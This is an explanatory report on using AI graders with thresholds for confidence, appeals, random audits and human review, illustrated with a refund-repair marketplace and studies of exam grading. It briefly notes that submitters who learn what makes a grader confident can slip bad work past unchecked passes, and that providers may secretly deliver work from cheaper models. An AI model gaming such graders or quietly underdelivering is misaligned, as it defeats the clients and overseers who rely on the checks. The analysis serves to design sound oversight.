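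Few clients would accept a 20% error rate on payments, and at a 5% error rate these graders would have left at least 79% of the work to people. The graders were all small models, and more accurate ones should leave less to people. In the main experiments, the correct labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the error rates measure how often the graders disagreed with that model. The basic guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many combinations of thresholds for the best one weakens it, and the researchers report a more cautious version that accounts for the search.

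Each of these guarantees assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. Some differences did little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots, applied them to answers from another, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, many of the results had changed, but the error rates stayed below the targets. Neither experiment involved submitters who wanted a particular verdict. A contractor who learns what makes the grader confident can get bad work past both the grader and the threshold, because confident passes are not sent to a person for review.

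### Why stated confidence may be a poor guide

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. A calibrated score matches the model's real accuracy, but it helps decide which cases to escalate only if it is also higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A grader that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores don't show which cases to escalate.

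The 70-billion-parameter model in *SCOPE* had almost exactly this problem. On one collection, its stated confidence was closer to its real accuracy than the researchers' own measure was. But in a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher stated confidence only about 48% of the time, no better than chance. With the researchers' measure, the right one scored higher 74% of the time. That measure averages the probabilities the model assigns to each answer over both orders of presentation, so the score is low when the model's verdict changes with the order.

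Jung and colleagues found that the confidence a model stated in its judgements was much too high. They instead estimated confidence by prompting the model five times, each time with a few example judgements from a different person or set of cases, and measuring how far the five results agreed. For GPT-4, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

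Repeating the same prompt works less well. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight models grade students' science answers five times each. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, but the majority verdicts were right only 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset and model size. The models' stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement between runs, but it separated right from wrong verdicts only weakly. With stated confidence and a 10% error limit, the larger models could have decided 4% to 31% of the cases on average. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, did better by adjusting the model's scores afterward and retraining it on teachers' corrections. Their system graded 35% to 65% of short answers at a level of agreement they consider equal to an expert's.

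Repeated runs of a grader can agree on a wrong score when they all rely on the same faulty input. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) describes an early grading system at ETH Zurich that converted handwritten physics exams into text and scored the text ten times. If the conversion misread a student's work, all ten scores could be wrong by about the same amount. Disagreement between graders that examine different evidence is a better sign of error than disagreement between repeated runs. A client who already runs both tests and a model on each refund repair can escalate the repairs on which they disagree, at no extra grading cost.

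Kortemeyer's newer system has GPT-6 Astra read the original pages and flag parts of an exam for human review, for instance because the writing is illegible or the student gave two conflicting answers. On 252 exams, the flags left 62.8% of the grading judgements to the model. The model's totals already followed the teaching assistants' closely (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), and removing the flagged parts raised this to 0.98. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because exams with fewer flagged parts have higher totals from both the model and the assistants. An operator who wants fewer errors also can't make the flagging stricter, because the model decides what to flag and gives no score on which to set a threshold.

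An examining body should send totals near the pass mark to a person even when the AI grader is confident, because a small error there can change the result. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's totals on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with the human totals but were 0.68 marks higher on average. That difference hardly matters to most students, but it can decide whether someone at the boundary passes.

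### Who appeals

Appeals are escalations that the submitter starts, so they mainly correct false failures. A contractor whose good repair fails has lost $500 and will probably complain, but one whose bad repair passes has good reason not to report it.

Appeals can also add false passes, because some people with bad work will appeal too. Suppose 90% of the wrongly failed contractors and 20% of the rightly failed ones appeal, and a human reviewer accepts 95% of good repairs and 10% of bad ones. The table applies these rates to the hypothetical refund grader, with 1,000 submissions in each pool.

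| | Skilled contractors | Open call |
|---|---|---|
| Good repairs that the grader failed | 40 | 10 |
| Good repairs that win on appeal | 34 | 9 |
| Bad repairs that win on appeal | 3 | 13 |
| Bad repairs that the grader passed | 40 | 160 |

Among skilled contractors, appeals remove most of the false failures at little cost. In the open call, appeals create more errors than they correct, because nearly all the failures are deserved. A fee refunded after a successful appeal would discourage weak appeals, but it may also deter people with good cases and little money, as the Texas rescoring fee showed.

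Appeals leave the false passes in the last row unchanged in both pools. The shop owner may discover some of them when customers receive two refunds, but a repair that leaves card details exposed could go unnoticed for years. When the pass is a licence or a permission, there may be no payer to complain. A low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that a grader rarely passes bad work.

### Auditing a random sample of passes

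Experts can find false passes by regrading a random sample of passed submissions. Suppose a marketplace passes 2,000 repairs in a month and audits 100 of them. If the experts find 4 bad repairs, the best estimate is that 4% of all the passes, about 80 repairs, were undeserved. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 20 to 200 repairs. Auditing 400 repairs and finding 16 bad ones would give the same estimate with an interval of roughly 50 to 125.

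An audit of passes measures the precision of a pass directly. The marketplace doesn't need to know the base rate or assume that the error rates from its calibration set still hold, so the estimate remains valid even if contractors have learned to exploit the grader. To estimate the false-pass rate, the marketplace also has to sample failed repairs. Experts may look less carefully if they know that every repair has already passed, and mixing in failed repairs and hiding all the verdicts avoids this. Auditing failed repairs also reveals false failures that nobody appealed.

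The marketplace may sensibly want to look harder at expensive jobs or new contractors. But a targeted sample usually contains a higher share of bad work than the rest, so finding 4 bad repairs in 100 suspicious ones does not mean there are 80 in 2,000. The analyst has to count these cases separately or weight them.

### What a closer inspection is worth

The value of a closer inspection of a single repair depends on how much the shop owner stands to lose without it. With the costs used earlier, a false pass costs the owner $900. A pass in the skilled pool is 95% likely to be deserved, so paying without further checks loses $45 on average. Even a perfectly reliable inspection is therefore worth at most $45, which is less than the $50 cost of half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

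In the open call, a pass is 54% likely to be deserved. Without an inspection, the owner would do better to refuse payment than to pay. Refusing loses $54 on average, so an inspection is worth up to $54. An inspection is worth most, $90, when the repair is 90% likely to be good, because paying and refusing then lose the same amount on average. It is worth less if the inspector makes mistakes.

Reviewing a failed repair in the skilled pool is worth only $20 to the owner on average, because 20% of those repairs are actually good and each good one is worth $100. The contractor has $500 at stake. An owner who decides alone what to review will therefore review fewer failures than the contractor would want, so contractors have good reason to want a right of appeal in the agreement.

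### How inspection changes the work

A contractor who expects an inspection may do better work, an effect these figures leave out. Suppose a careful repair costs the contractor $300 in time and a hasty one costs $50. Cheap tests pass 95% of the careful repairs and 70% of the hasty ones. If these tests alone decide whether the contractor receives a $500 fee, hasty work is more profitable, earning an average of $300 after costs compared with $175 for careful work.

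The owner could raise the fee to $1,000, which would make careful and hasty work equally profitable, or keep it at $500 and inspect a random 40% of the repairs that pass. If an inspection has a 90% chance of catching a hasty repair, and a contractor who is caught gets nothing, careful work becomes slightly more profitable. Payments and inspections together cost less than the higher fee if each inspection costs less than $1,250. Auditing only 5% would barely change the contractor's calculation unless those who were caught also had to pay a penalty of about $3,500.

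*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, March 2026) analyses this kind of agreement in general. A client buys work from an AI provider and cannot see whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. The client first gets a cheap, rough evaluation. The contract states in advance which results will lead to a costly inspection and what the provider earns in each case. In one example, good work is worth $2 to the client and costs the provider $1, and the cheap evaluation reveals nothing. Only an inspection can give the provider a financial reason to do good work, and the inspection costs $1, so the client gains nothing from a job that should have created $1 of value.

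The researchers calculated the best contract for two sets of real evaluation data. For answers to general questions, the cheap evaluation checked whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and in the costly one a person compared the answer with a reference. Under the best contract, the client would inspect only the short answers. It would pay $0.47 for a short answer that beat the reference and $0.03 for any long answer. The client would gain 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection, assuming each winning answer was worth $2.

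The other data came from AI models repairing software. Each repair first faced 2 tests, and an inspection meant running 8 more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to inspect after a repair had passed both initial tests. When tests cost more, it was better to inspect only after both had failed, and when they cost more still, it was better not to inspect at all. A plausible reason for inspecting only after two failures is that a strong model seldom fails both tests, so the client seldom pays for an inspection. Inspecting successes is therefore not always the cheapest way to encourage good work, although it is the only way to find false passes.

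A provider who cares only about average earnings is equally motivated by a 50% chance of an inspection that pays $100 for good work and a 5% chance of one that pays $1,000. A client who inspects at random can therefore always do better by inspecting less often and raising the prize, so no contract is optimal. Few real contractors would accept such a gamble. Saig and colleagues show that an optimal contract does exist if inspections can only lower the payment, as in most audits, or if the client can't commit to an inspection rate. In the second case, the provider believes an announced rate only if the client would be equally well off inspecting or not. Under either restriction, random inspection never costs the client more than a fixed rule about what to inspect, and sometimes costs less.

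### The limits of human reviewers

Human review is expensive and slow, and delays can change the outcome of a case. Under *ERC-8183*, for example, anyone can trigger a refund once the deadline passes, so a contractor whose repair is still awaiting review gets the same result as one whose repair failed.

Reviewers also disagree most about the cases they are most likely to receive. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgements for each of a sample of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer on pairs that the models had decided, compared with 82% on pairs that the models had declined to decide. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore weaker evidence on an escalated case than on an ordinary one. The operator may need two reviewers for large payments.

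A more serious problem arises if the reviewer tends to accept the machine's decision. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a deliberately wrong score of five out of ten. Some saw work that deserved an eight, and others saw work that deserved a two. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague, then asked for a final grade.

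Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that when a score was too harsh, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they believed the score came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers deferred to the AI's harsh scores even though they rated it as less fair and less competent than a colleague. The effect was strongest among younger and more technically confident teachers. The experiment used one task with an unusually clear right answer, and teachers with a heavier workload or vaguer criteria might behave differently. The finding is still relevant to appeals, which are mostly about harsh verdicts.

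In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions, and seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, even though the two overlapped. In the 2023 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases are best decided by a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than by a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

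Warning reviewers that the AI can make errors may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a classification experiment in which 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that some advice is wrong is easier than correcting a particular verdict. A stronger safeguard is to have the reviewer grade the refund repair before seeing the automated verdict, and to bring in a second person if the two verdicts differ.
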